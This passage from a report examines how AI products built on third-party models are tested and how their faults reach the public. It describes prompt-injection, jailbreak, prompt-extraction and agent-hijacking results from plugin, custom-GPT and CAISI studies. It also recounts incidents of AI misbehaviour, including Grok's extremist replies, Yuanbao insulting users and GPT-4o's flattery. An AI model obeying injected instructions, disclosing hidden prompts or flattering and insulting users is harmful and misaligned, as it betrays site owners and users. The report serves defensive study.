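Some recent models do much better. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and Opus 5 later improved on it. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. These are Anthropic's figures for its own software, and another company's product could have weaker safeguards or give the model riskier tools.

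Attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at very different rates depending on the product. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, the technology news site VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic also tests its browser extension with the model alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. An integrator could make the same comparison to measure how much protection its own filters add.

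### A government portal

Suppose a city adds an assistant to its website that answers questions about benefits, permits and taxes from a database of current policies.

A model with retrieval should invent fewer facts. Without documents, the five models in RAG-Safety-Bench answered only 4% to 10% of the harmless questions correctly, compared with at least 82% when they had the right article. But when they had a mixture of useful and distracting passages, they got 20% to 33% right. The city therefore needs a search that finds the current rule and leaves out similar ones.

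The assistant might also answer from memory instead of using the database. When An and colleagues asked harmless questions and supplied only random paragraphs, some models still answered correctly from memory in up to 29% of cases. On the portal, an assistant that did this might give last year's income limit, and a resident would have good reason to believe it was current.

Harmful answers could become more common. A page on how inspectors detect undeclared income is accurate and harmless, but a model could turn it into advice on hiding income, much as one model did with the paragraph about police trackers. The size of this risk is unknown because none of these experiments used a policy database. There is less reason to worry about ordinary questions, because Yu and colleagues found no significant loss of safety on harmless requests.

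Hidden instructions are a small risk if only trusted officials can edit the database. The risk grows if the assistant also reads residents' letters, attachments or outside websites, and it is more serious if the assistant can change an application as well as answer questions.

China's 2025 guidelines advise departments to test the data attached to a model, and these experiments suggest how to do it. Before launch, the city could give the assistant the same questions with different documents:

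| Documents | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| None | Say that it has no source (the results also serve as a baseline) |
| The current policy | State the rule correctly |
| The current policy and last year's version | Use the current one |
| Related policies without the answer | Say that it can't find the answer, and not fill the gap from memory |
| A page with details that could help someone cheat | Explain the rules without helping the person break them |
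| A page with a planted instruction | Ignore the instruction |

Asking 200 ordinary questions and 200 harmful ones with each of these six sets of documents would produce 2,400 answers. Testing with both three and ten documents at a time would double that. Officials who know the rules would have to settle the cases where automated judges disagree.

They would also have to decide what counts as harmful. An and colleagues' test treats personal financial advice and some legal advice as unsafe, but the city may want its portal to explain how a benefit rule applies to someone's income. A standard safety test could lower the portal's score for giving that explanation.

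The testers should first supply the documents directly, so that they can tell which ones cause a problem, and then repeat the questions with the portal's real search. They would need to run the tests again when a department adds a large batch of documents, not just when the supplier changes the model. With the new documents, the assistant might answer a harmful question that it had refused only because the database had no answer.

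## Who tests live products: measurements and surveys

Few companies publish tests of their finished AI products, but outsiders can learn about these products by measuring them over the internet or asking developers about their working practices. A measurement can reveal a fault, but not whether anyone had looked for it. Developers can say whether they looked, but outsiders can't judge from their answers how carefully they did so.

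### Chatbots on 10,000 websites

Many small organisations add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, ready-made software that passes visitors' questions to a commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT. The plugin's maker is an intermediary between the model's developer and the website's owner. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 such plugins in *When AI Meets the Web*. They installed each one on their own test site, then searched a public archive of web pages for traces of it on other sites. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. Many of the sites belong to businesses and shops, and others to local governments, universities and international airports.

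Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 of the websites in the 2024 list, accepted a record of the conversation from the visitor's browser without checking that it was genuine. A visitor could therefore give the model instructions with more authority than a visitor should have, and bypass its training to put the site owner's instructions first. Because the flaw was in the plugins, testing the model alone could not have found it.

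When Kaya and colleagues checked 200 of those sites by hand, 125 had a working chatbot. On another 37, the chatbot appeared on the page but didn't work. Thirteen of these sites had used up their OpenAI allowance, and two showed an error message that the model was "deprecated", meaning that its supplier was retiring or had already retired it. The owners either hadn't noticed that their chatbot was broken or hadn't repaired it, so it seems unlikely that they were testing it for subtler faults.

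The flaw also let the researchers see real system prompts, which outsiders rarely can. They tried 300 chatbots that use the most common plugin, and 219 returned text that looked like a system prompt. A plain request worked only 1% of the time. About three-quarters of the prompts were minor variations on ready-made templates, such as those the plugin's maker supplies, and 97% told the chatbot to turn away questions outside its subject. The researchers had no originals to compare these texts with, so some may be the models' paraphrases. But if most site owners do keep a template almost unchanged, a good test of that template would help thousands of them, because they would share any weakness in it.

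Few of the chatbots could do more than talk. By April 2025, two months after the same plugin's maker introduced tools, 144 chatbots, on about 2% of the sites with the plugin, had at least one tool switched on. The most common tools were web search and appointment booking, and 42 chatbots had tools built by their sites' own developers for jobs such as tracking orders.

Trying out these tools could have changed something on a real site, so the researchers built an imitation of a shop's chatbot and tested it with 11 models. A strict system prompt stopped ordinary visitor messages from getting the chatbot to do unrelated work, but it did not reduce misuse of a tool that sends notifications to staff. Visitors' attempts to misuse that tool succeeded in about 37% of runs under both the loosest and the strictest prompt, and nearly all the successes came from four of the models. A site owner who tested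 only whether the chatbot stays on its subject would miss this problem, and might also miss that a different model would mostly solve it.

Fifteen of the plugins can collect text from the website for the chatbot to use, without separating the owner's text from what customers write. On 13 of 100 randomly chosen shop websites, the chatbot repeated details from customer reviews. The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the result shows only that strangers' text reaches the model, not that anyone has exploited it. Most of the affected plugins don't show the retrieved text in their logs, so if a review did contain a hidden instruction, the owner would have trouble finding out why the chatbot was behaving strangely.

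In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues reported the conversation flaw to the makers of all eight plugins. Four replied within three days. The maker of the most common plugin had fixed it by December. That plugin runs through its maker's servers, so site owners presumably didn't have to do anything. Another maker left the flaw in place because some customers' workflows depended on it, but added a warning to the logs. Most of the others did not reply or took no action.

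Security researchers had already found more than ten ordinary web vulnerabilities in each of two of these plugins, but no one noticed the conversation flaw for almost two years. This suggests that people were testing the plugins as web software but not as a layer around a language model. This gap in testing may be smaller at larger suppliers of customer service software, such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the study left out.

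### Custom GPTs

OpenAI's customers can build a "custom GPT" without programming. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, files and tools, and about three million exist. OpenAI supplies the model, the basic tools and the store, so the person who builds a custom GPT has much less control over the product than a carmaker has over a car.

*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested 96 GPTs, the 12 top-ranked in each of eight store categories. More than three-quarters used basic tools such as web search, image generation or code execution. About a third had custom tools that connected them to other services, and only five had their own files.

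A single simple request got 77 of the 96 GPTs (80.2%) to disclose their hidden instructions. The most effective of the more elaborate methods worked on 16 of the remaining 19. All the GPTs with custom tools or files also disclosed details about them. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier five-month study of 10,000 GPTs in which nearly 90% of the system prompts were exposed, so the result is probably not limited to their sample.

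Disclosure alone may do little damage. Some builders might not mind people reading their instructions, and may have decided that protecting them wasn't worth the trouble. Misuse of tools is more serious. When the researchers directly asked GPTs to use a tool in a way that breaks OpenAI's rules, between 33% and 48% complied, depending on the tool. When the same request was in a file or another application that the GPT read, more than 90% complied on average. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried each request three times and counted a GPT as complying if it did so at least once.

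The shared platform is probably partly to blame, since all 12 of the GPTs in the category for OpenAI's own creations disclosed their instructions and the problem with files was nearly universal. But builders could have made the attacks less effective. When Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the GPTs with a few protective sentences in their instructions, the same attacks were less successful. A builder can add such sentences in minutes and check them by typing the simple request into the finished GPT.

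### Model servers open to the internet

Organisations that run open-weight models themselves don't depend on a platform like OpenAI's, but they have to secure their own servers. In January 2026, the American security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a count of servers that anyone on the internet could reach. *Silent Brothers*, the report from SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, counted 175,108 machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for running language models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so someone had changed a setting on each machine, perhaps without realising what it did.

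China had the largest share of the machines, a little over 30% according to The Hacker News (2026), or roughly 53,000. The total is less alarming than it looks because it includes every machine that appeared at any point in the companies' 293 days of scanning. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 machines, or 13%, produced three-quarters of the sightings, and that number is a better guide to how many were open for long periods.

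The most worrying figure in the SentinelLABS report is that 48% of the servers had models that support tool calls. SentinelLABS got this from the list of abilities that each server returns when queried, which doesn't show whether any software was connected to carry out the calls. The share of servers that could open files or operate another program may therefore be much smaller.

At least 201 machines had standard "uncensored" system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. This is a tiny fraction, although the scan could detect only prompts that the server disclosed. The operators of these machines deliberately used an added layer, the system prompt, to make the model less safe.

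The scan gives little indication of how many of these machines were part of finished products. Many were on home or telecom networks, where a hobbyist's computer looks much like a small clinic's. For 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, the companies could not determine what kind of network they were on. DeepSeek or another developer would have no way to contact many of the operators to warn them about a dangerous fault.

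The scan also doesn't show how many machines ran DeepSeek's models. The three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. But DeepSeek built its small distilled versions of R1 on Llama and Qwen models, so a scan that sorts models by family may count them under those names.

A year earlier, during the rush to install R1, the Chinese security company Qi An Xin had warned that nearly 90% of privately run model servers lacked protection. That percentage depends heavily on which servers the company could see. A scan from the internet would miss every server behind a hospital's or district office's firewall, and those servers are better protected. The figure therefore doesn't show that 90% of the Chinese organisations running DeepSeek's models had left them open.

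All three companies sell security products or services, so they benefit when customers worry about exposed servers. Their counts are still worth considering because other researchers can repeat an internet scan, but interpreting them requires more care, especially the figure for tools. Securing a server also does not mean that anyone has tested the assistant running on it.

### What developers say they do

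For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 integrators (people who build software on existing models) and then surveyed another 86.

Of the 16 interviewees, 14 said they test for AI failures, and ten put together a set of test cases. Developers could truthfully tell a regulator that they had tested their product after doing very different amounts of work. One picked some questions at random and looked at whether the answers seemed safe. Another scored answers automatically and sent the worst ones to human reviewers.

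Half of the interviewees said they relied on their model or data suppliers to have followed good practice. One explained the popularity of Meta's models by saying, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Only five described reading about a model's weaknesses before choosing it. Some integrators, then, rely on the supplier's reputation instead of a test, although the supplier has never seen the finished product.

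Developers in the survey rated how often they do particular things, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical priority). Testing for harmful or unreliable output averaged 3.22. Testing for misuse by customers averaged 2.94, and 27% of respondents gave it low priority. Collecting users' feedback about failures scored lowest, at 2.86, and about one in eight respondents never did it. Skipping this is risky for anyone who uses a hosted model, because complaints may be the first sign that the supplier has changed it.

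Developers did less than they would have liked, and the two difficulties they rated highest were poor documentation of the models and a shortage of staff. Another common complaint was the lack of suitable tests. One interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Some company rules were too vague to follow. For example, one developer had to avoid "untrusted" outside software but had no definition of the word. Another developer described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for failures.

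Actual practice is probably worse than these answers suggest. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, and 13 came to an interview. They found the other interviewees through their own contacts, and left out two people whose answers weren't useful. People who volunteer an hour to discuss AI safety probably care about it more than most, and people tend to overstate how often they do what they think they should. The survey measured how high a priority testing was, not how many tests anyone ran or what the results were.

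The sample also excludes much of what matters most here, because the researchers deliberately studied general software rather than fields such as medical devices, where strict safety rules already apply. About one in ten participants worked on something whose failure could kill or injure people. Some worked with image models rather than chatbots. These developers may test far less than a carmaker with a department of safety engineers and far more than a small shop with a plugin.

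### What companies publish about their agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for published evidence from larger companies on 30 widely used AI agents, which are products that can carry out a task in several steps with tools and little supervision. These include ChatGPT Agent, the web browser Perplexity Comet and business software from Microsoft and Salesforce. The researchers searched websites, documentation and papers for 45 kinds of information about each agent, as of the end of 2025, but did not test the agents.

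| What the company had published or set up | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety document about the agent, not just the model | 4 |
| Evidence of safety tests by another organisation | 3 |

The four agents with their own safety documents were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The three with evidence of outside testing were Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. All of these come from companies that also make the underlying model. Most of the other agents run on another company's model, usually GPT, Claude or Gemini, and none of the companies that make them had published a safety document for the agent or evidence of outside testing.

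Products with parts from several companies need a separate test more than ChatGPT Agent does. OpenAI controls the model, the instructions and most of the tools in ChatGPT Agent, so its tests of the model already cover a good part of the product. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers concentrate on the language model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it.

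HubSpot's Breeze, a set of agents for sales, marketing and customer service, shows how the gap can arise. HubSpot builds it on OpenAI's models, and business customers configure their own agents with templates, so neither HubSpot nor its customers can see the whole product. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but does not publish the method or the results. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally publish data security certificates rather than tests of how an agent behaves. These certificates are useful, but they don't show whether an agent makes mistakes such as sending a refund to the wrong customer.

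The HubSpot case also shows that a company may test a product without publishing the results. Companies may keep results private because attackers could use them, customers might misread them, or the results are bad. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, though the others may still have had information to add.

The same caution applies to the Chinese agents. Only one of the five had a published safety framework, although two native Chinese speakers had checked for documents in Mandarin. But a company that files a public service in China gives its safety assessment to the regulator, and the procedure doesn't require it to show the assessment to customers. The Index measures only what a buyer or a journalist can find out, so it would miss an assessment that only the regulator has seen.

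### What government evaluators test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. These evaluations mostly concern the models, not the products built with them.

| Model | What CAISI tested | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | The models, and simple agents that used them in a simulated environment | Attempts to get round refusals and to take over agents |
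| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | The model, with a standard agent program for some tasks | None; the evaluation covers ability and cost |
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (2026) | The model | Attempts to get round refusals and to take over agents, and requests for help with biology and hacking |

In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The test therefore left out the extra safety checks that DeepSeek uses in its own app and offers to companies that call its hosted models. When CAISI used publicly known methods of getting around refusals, the DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of the harmful requests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. These figures apply to a company that downloads R1 and adds no filter of its own, but they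 may be too high for a company that adds one.

The tests of agents more closely resemble the use of a real product. CAISI gave each agent an ordinary task and placed malicious instructions in the material it had to read. NIST reports that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using leading American models. Some sent fraudulent emails or passed on login details in the simulation.

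That is a useful warning for a company planning an assistant that reads customers' emails. But it doesn't show what would happen in that company's product, which might not be allowed to send emails or might ask the user before sending one.

The evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows how much a result can depend on who chooses the tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On a different set, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes deliberate selection less likely. But CAISI is part of a government that sees China as its main rival in AI, and DeepSeek sells its models. Whichever report an integrator finds more convincing, it has good reason to test the model on the tasks its product will perform.

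In its later evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model potentially harder to manipulate than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. That result may not hold after an integrator fine-tunes the model.

Evaluators also have only a rough idea of where these models are used. When NIST assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, it used Hugging Face downloads as a sign of adoption. The model had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month. One download can lead to a student's experiment or to an assistant used by 20,000 civil servants, so download counts are little help in deciding which products to test first.

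Officials in Guangzhou receive two test accounts, which let them compare the service with and without the company's added moderation. They therefore test something closer to the finished product than CAISI does when it tests downloaded weights. But they test before launch, so their results may no longer hold after an update.

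## Incident reports from integrated assistants

Some faults get through every test before launch, and the public usually learns about them from a user's video or screenshot. If the company then explains what happened, the case can show which layer failed and who could repair it. One such fault, in a car sold in China, closely resembles the imagined request to switch off lane assist.

### The Lynk & Co Z20 crash

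On 25 February 2026, a man was driving a Z20, an electric SUV from Geely's Lynk & Co brand, at high speed on an unlit highway. He asked the car to turn off the reading light, and it turned off all the lights, including the headlights. When he asked it to turn them back on, the assistant replied that the "operation could not be completed", according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. The car then hit the guardrail. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported no injuries.

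Accounts differ on details that an investigator would need. Internet Info Agency first reported that the crash happened in the early hours of 25 February, then later reported that it happened in the evening. It also reported that the assistant failed to respond when the driver tried to wake it, which would be a different fault from refusing the command. The driver's words are also uncertain. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) quotes "turn off the reading light", but an Internet Info Agency report of 1 March has "turn off all reading lights". If he said "all", missing the single word "reading" would have left the car with an instruction to turn off all lights.

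By the afternoon of 26 February, people online were criticising the car for letting a voice command turn off all its lights while in Drive. That evening Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, confirmed the incident and apologised on Weibo. The company had already sent an over-the-air update. Drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*.

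None of these reports establishes whether a large language model handled the request. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that the problem lay in voice recognition and control logic. That description would fit a language model and older software that matches phrases to a fixed list of commands equally well.

A language model may have handled the request. A year before the crash, Geely had announced that it was distilling DeepSeek's R1 into a model that operates vehicle functions, though this doesn't show that the Z20 used that model. But Internet Info Agency's *Lynk & Co Z20 Receives LYNK Flyme Auto 2.5.0 Update* (2026) lists better offline command recognition separately from better AI conversations, so a request about a light might never reach a language model. That update came six months after the crash, and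 the car may have worked differently in February.

It is also unclear whose software was at fault. The Z20 runs a version of Flyme Auto, a cockpit operating system that the suppliers ECARX and Meizu developed together. ECARX's *Flyme Auto 2.0* reports that the system is in 47 vehicle variants and more than 3.14 million cars. Other car models could have had the same fault if it was in the shared software, but probably not if it was in Lynk & Co's own settings.

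### A repair that did not need a better model

Lynk & Co could fix the headlights without settling any of this. The update, as Mu described it, limits what the assistant can do to the car. If the speech recogniser again drops the word "reading", or a language model again picks the wrong command, the assistant still sends the request to turn off the headlights, but the vehicle software rejects it because the car is moving. The same limit would keep working if a supplier replaced the model with a worse one.

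Engineers call this kind of protection an interlock, which prevents an action unless a condition holds. Many automatic cars, for example, won't shift out of Park until the driver presses the brake. The Z20's centralised electronics initially failed to keep permissions for safety-critical functions separate, according to the Internet Info Agency's 1 March report. The update adds the sort of check that Afroze and colleagues proposed for a separate enforcement layer.

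Interlocks are also much easier to test than language, because nobody can list every way a driver might ask the assistant to turn on a light. An assistant with 300 vehicle functions and three vehicle states (parked, moving slowly and moving fast) has 900 combinations, and engineers can decide whether to allow each one.

This limit inconveniences few drivers, since few have a good reason to turn off their headlights by voice while moving. Limits on other functions are harder to set. Opening a window at speed may be a nuisance or what the driver wants, and a rule that blocks too much would make the assistant useless.

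The limit also covers only the headlights. Wipers, mirrors and doors need their own rules, and someone has to think of them before a driver encounters a problem. The announced repair doesn't explain why the driver couldn't turn the lights back on. A safer design would let almost any input switch the headlights on but require a deliberate one to switch them off.

A physical switch would help with that, because it would work even when the assistant didn't. Thirteen days before the crash, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft standard that would require physical controls for several essential functions, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). These include turn signals and windscreen wipers, according to Internet Info Agency. Mu's statement, as quoted in the press, doesn't specify whether "manually"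 means with a physical switch or on the touchscreen.

### Other brands and the question of a recall

After the crash, owners of other cars tried similar commands. A comparison by Internet Info Agency on 27 February found large differences:

| Brand | Response to a voice command to turn off the lights while driving |
|---|---|
| Zeekr | Obeyed "turn off all lights" |
| Deepal (S05 model) | Obeyed, and turned off the exterior lights |
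| Tesla | Told the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | Required the car to be in Park |
| XPeng | Allowed it only through a shortcut that the owner had set up |

Zeekr's customer support said that its cars normally don't allow a voice command to turn off the headlights while driving. That was evidently the intention, but owners found otherwise. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) gives the likely reason, citing the website CnEVPost. Cars mostly blocked commands that named the headlights, but some models accepted a vague request about "all" lights, so testing only "turn off the headlights" would have missed the problem. This suggests that some makers had foreseen the danger but blocked certain phrases instead of the action itself.

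Internet Info Agency reported that by 8 March, Zeekr had changed how its assistant handles vague commands and was reviewing safety functions across its whole range. If Zeekr changed only how the assistant interprets commands, its fix is weaker than Lynk & Co's, because another unexpected phrase could still get through. The reports describe no change by Deepal.

Both brands had announced DeepSeek integrations a year earlier. According to TechNode (2025), Zeekr put R1 into its Eva voice assistant and said this would help connect the assistant to vehicle controls. Deepal's update brought longer conversations and information retrieval, according to Gasgoo's *DEEPAL rolls out DEEPAL OS 3.0 OTA update with DeepSeek AI improvements* (2025). These announcements are weak evidence that DeepSeek's models had anything to do with the lights, because such announcements were common at the time and an assistant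 can use a language model for conversation and simpler software for switches.

According to Caixin, Lynk & Co had not formally recalled the Z20 by 2 March, and some experts thought it should. Under Chinese rules on vehicle updates, an update meant to remove a safety defect counts as a recall. Zhang described the incident as a stage in the development of intelligent cars rather than a failure of product quality, but headlights that go out on a dark highway seem clearly to be a safety defect.

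A recall need not delay repairs. Nio recalled 246,229 cars because their instrument and control screens could go black, and planned to repair them through remote and in-person software updates, according to OECD's *Nio Recalls Over 246,000 EVs Due to AI-Related Software Malfunction* (2026). The recall made public the number of cars, the models and the production years. The press reports on the Z20 don't include how many cars needed the update or had installed it.

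### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when its account on the social network X replied to unrelated questions. The next evening, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, Gizmodo reported. The change added an instruction to give a specific answer on a political topic.

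xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised more checks on employees who edit the prompt. It also published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as The Decoder (2025) reported. xAI had blamed the same kind of change for an incident that February.

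Less than eight weeks later, bad instructions reached Grok by a different route. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the reply bot, and the update restored old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code and restructured the system. Checks on who may edit a prompt offer little protection if other software can add text to it, so a company also needs to inspect the model's complete input.

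Musk gave a somewhat different explanation. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. Three days later he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reported. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, also pointed to the unfiltered internet text used to train models, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

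These explanations can both be true. Given the timing, the old instructions probably triggered the July outburst, and the model's training may have determined what it said. If so, removing the instructions was a quick fix for the product, but another careless prompt could produce something similar until xAI changed the model.

xAI was both the upstream developer and the integrator. It made the model, wrote the instructions and ran the account, so it could search its own code for the cause and switch off the bot without asking anyone. If a carmaker's assistant started behaving this way after an update, the carmaker could switch it off just as quickly, but it might have to wait for its supplier to find out whether the model had changed. On xAI's account, both faults were in the reply bot on X, so other companies that called the same model with their own prompts would probably not have had them.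 A test of the bare model would have missed them as well.

### Insults from Yuanbao

Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao, which is built into WeChat, has tens of millions of daily users. In early January 2026, one of them asked it to fix code for an emoji feature that no longer responded to double clicks. Yuanbao called the request "stupid" and told the user to "get lost", according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). The user posted screenshots on the social network RedNote.

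Tencent apologised under a post about a rude reply from its AI. According to Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, the company had checked its logs and found that the user had not provoked the reply and that no employee had written it. Tencent called the reply a rare model malfunction and began an internal review.

It is unclear which model malfunctioned. Yuanbao offers both DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's own Hunyuan, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). If Hunyuan produced the reply, Tencent could retrain it. If R1 did, Tencent could still alter its own copy or filter the replies, but DeepSeek and other companies running R1 would have had reason to want details of the malfunction.

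The review did not prevent another insult. On Lunar New Year's Eve in February, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a greeting image, then several changes to it. After about five requests, the app replaced his good wishes with a vulgar insult about the reader's mother, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026). Tencent blamed the model's handling of long exchanges and said it had urgently corrected the problem. The two cases may have had different causes, since one involved code and the other an image. A filter that checks only text replies could miss words drawn inside a picture.

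A smaller company had similar trouble in May 2026, when a user of the Chinese accounting app Feiya recorded a clothing purchase for their father and the app's AI compared the clothes to funeral attire. The company blamed a flaw in the AI model but responded with urgent fixes and stricter content moderation, according to the OECD's *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* (2026). That is a sensible response from an integrator that can't retrain its model, but a remark about funeral clothes is harder to filter than an insult because it contains no forbidden word.

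### How long the repairs took

| Incident | Layer that failed | Who noticed | Who could repair it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Users of X | xAI | Less than two days after the change |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that added old instructions | Users of X | xAI | 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot |
| Yuanbao, January 2026 | Model, according to Tencent | Users | Tencent, and perhaps DeepSeek | Unknown |
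| Yuanbao, February 2026 | Model's handling of long exchanges, according to Tencent | A user | Tencent | At most nine days after the insult |
| Lynk & Co Z20, February 2026 | Interpretation of the command, and no limit on the headlights | The driver | Lynk & Co | One to two days after the crash |
| Feiya, May 2026 | Model, according to the company | A user | The app's maker, through moderation | Unknown |

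These repair times don't all measure the same thing. Grok's is measured from when the fault entered the product. The Z20's is measured from the crash, but Lynk & Co launched the car in late 2024, so the fault could have been there for more than a year. Public embarrassment probably also sped up the repairs. A driver who complained privately that the wrong light had gone out might have waited much longer for a fix.

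### Why press reports cannot give rates

Calculating how often assistants fail requires knowing how many failures occurred and how many times people used the assistants. Press reports provide neither number. Ismail notes that proof of what happened and an acknowledgement from the carmaker are both rare in cases like the Z20's. Without the dashcam video, the crash might have looked like a driver's mistake.

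Some failures are much easier to notice than others. A user who is insulted can post a screenshot, but a resident who gets last year's income limit from a government chatbot may never learn that it was wrong. Large products also attract more reports, even if they fail less often. If Yuanbao had 20 million conversations a day and insulted someone in one out of every 10 million, there would still be two insults a day for users to report.

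Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they rely heavily on the same press reports. The AI Incident Database has one report for the January Yuanbao case, the Business Insider article about one user. But TechNode reported that several users had shared screenshots and recordings of abuse, so one entry may represent many failures. Databases may also include failures that AI didn't cause. The OECD's monitor lists Nio's screen blackouts as AI-related, although a screen can go black without any AI being at fault.

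The owners who tried "turn off all lights" in their own cars produced better evidence, because a single successful attempt proves that a car can obey the command, though not how often drivers say those words on a dark road. To measure a failure rate, a tester has to give many cars the same set of commands and count the failures. In J.D. Power's *2024中国智能座舱研究* (2024), a study with Tongji University, voice assistants in award-winning cars succeeded with 98.6% of commands for common functions. At ten commands a day, that would mean about one failure a week, and nearly all of these failures would presumably be harmless.

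Once vehicle software blocks the assistant from turning off the headlights in a moving car, it can also record each attempt. Carmakers could then divide the number of blocked attempts by the total number of voice commands to estimate how often the assistant tries to do this, without waiting for another crash.

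## How fixes reach products: evidence from code repositories

Lynk & Co could correct its headlights within two days because it controlled both the faulty layer and the over-the-air updates. A fault in the model itself takes more work to fix because the correction has to get from the upstream developer to each integrator. Carmakers and hospitals rarely publish how long that takes. Open-source programmers work in public on sites such as GitHub, where each saved change to a project's code (a commit) has a date and usually a short explanation. Those records are the best evidence so far on how quickly products change models.

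### Changes behind an unchanged name

The fastest way to deliver a fix is to change the model but keep its name, as DeepSeek did with "deepseek-flash". OpenAI did this twice within a week in April 2025, and the second change undid the first.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update made GPT-4o, which answered users in ChatGPT, much more flattering. The updated model also reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could tell that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

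The update had done well in most of OpenAI's tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. It combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before launch measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

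Like xAI with Grok, OpenAI was both developer and integrator, so it could act alone. An outside company whose product called the model by a name that always points to the latest version would have received such a fault and its correction automatically, possibly without knowing about either. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

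DeepSeek has changed the model behind a name many times. In February 2025, a product that called "deepseek-reasoner" got R1. According to DeepSeek's change log, the same name later led to six other models:

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-reasoner" |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
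| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |
| 24 July 2026 | None (the end date that DeepSeek had announced for the name) |

DeepSeek replaced V3.1-Terminus after a week, so an integrator that began a two-week test on the day of its release would have finished with a different model. Developers did not always get a warning, either. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025), an e-mail to developers about V3.1, is dated 22 August and describes the switch as already complete.

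### When integrators have to change the code

A product that uses a pinned model version gets a fix only when someone edits its code. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied what programmers do when they have to change the code because the supplier is shutting down the old model.

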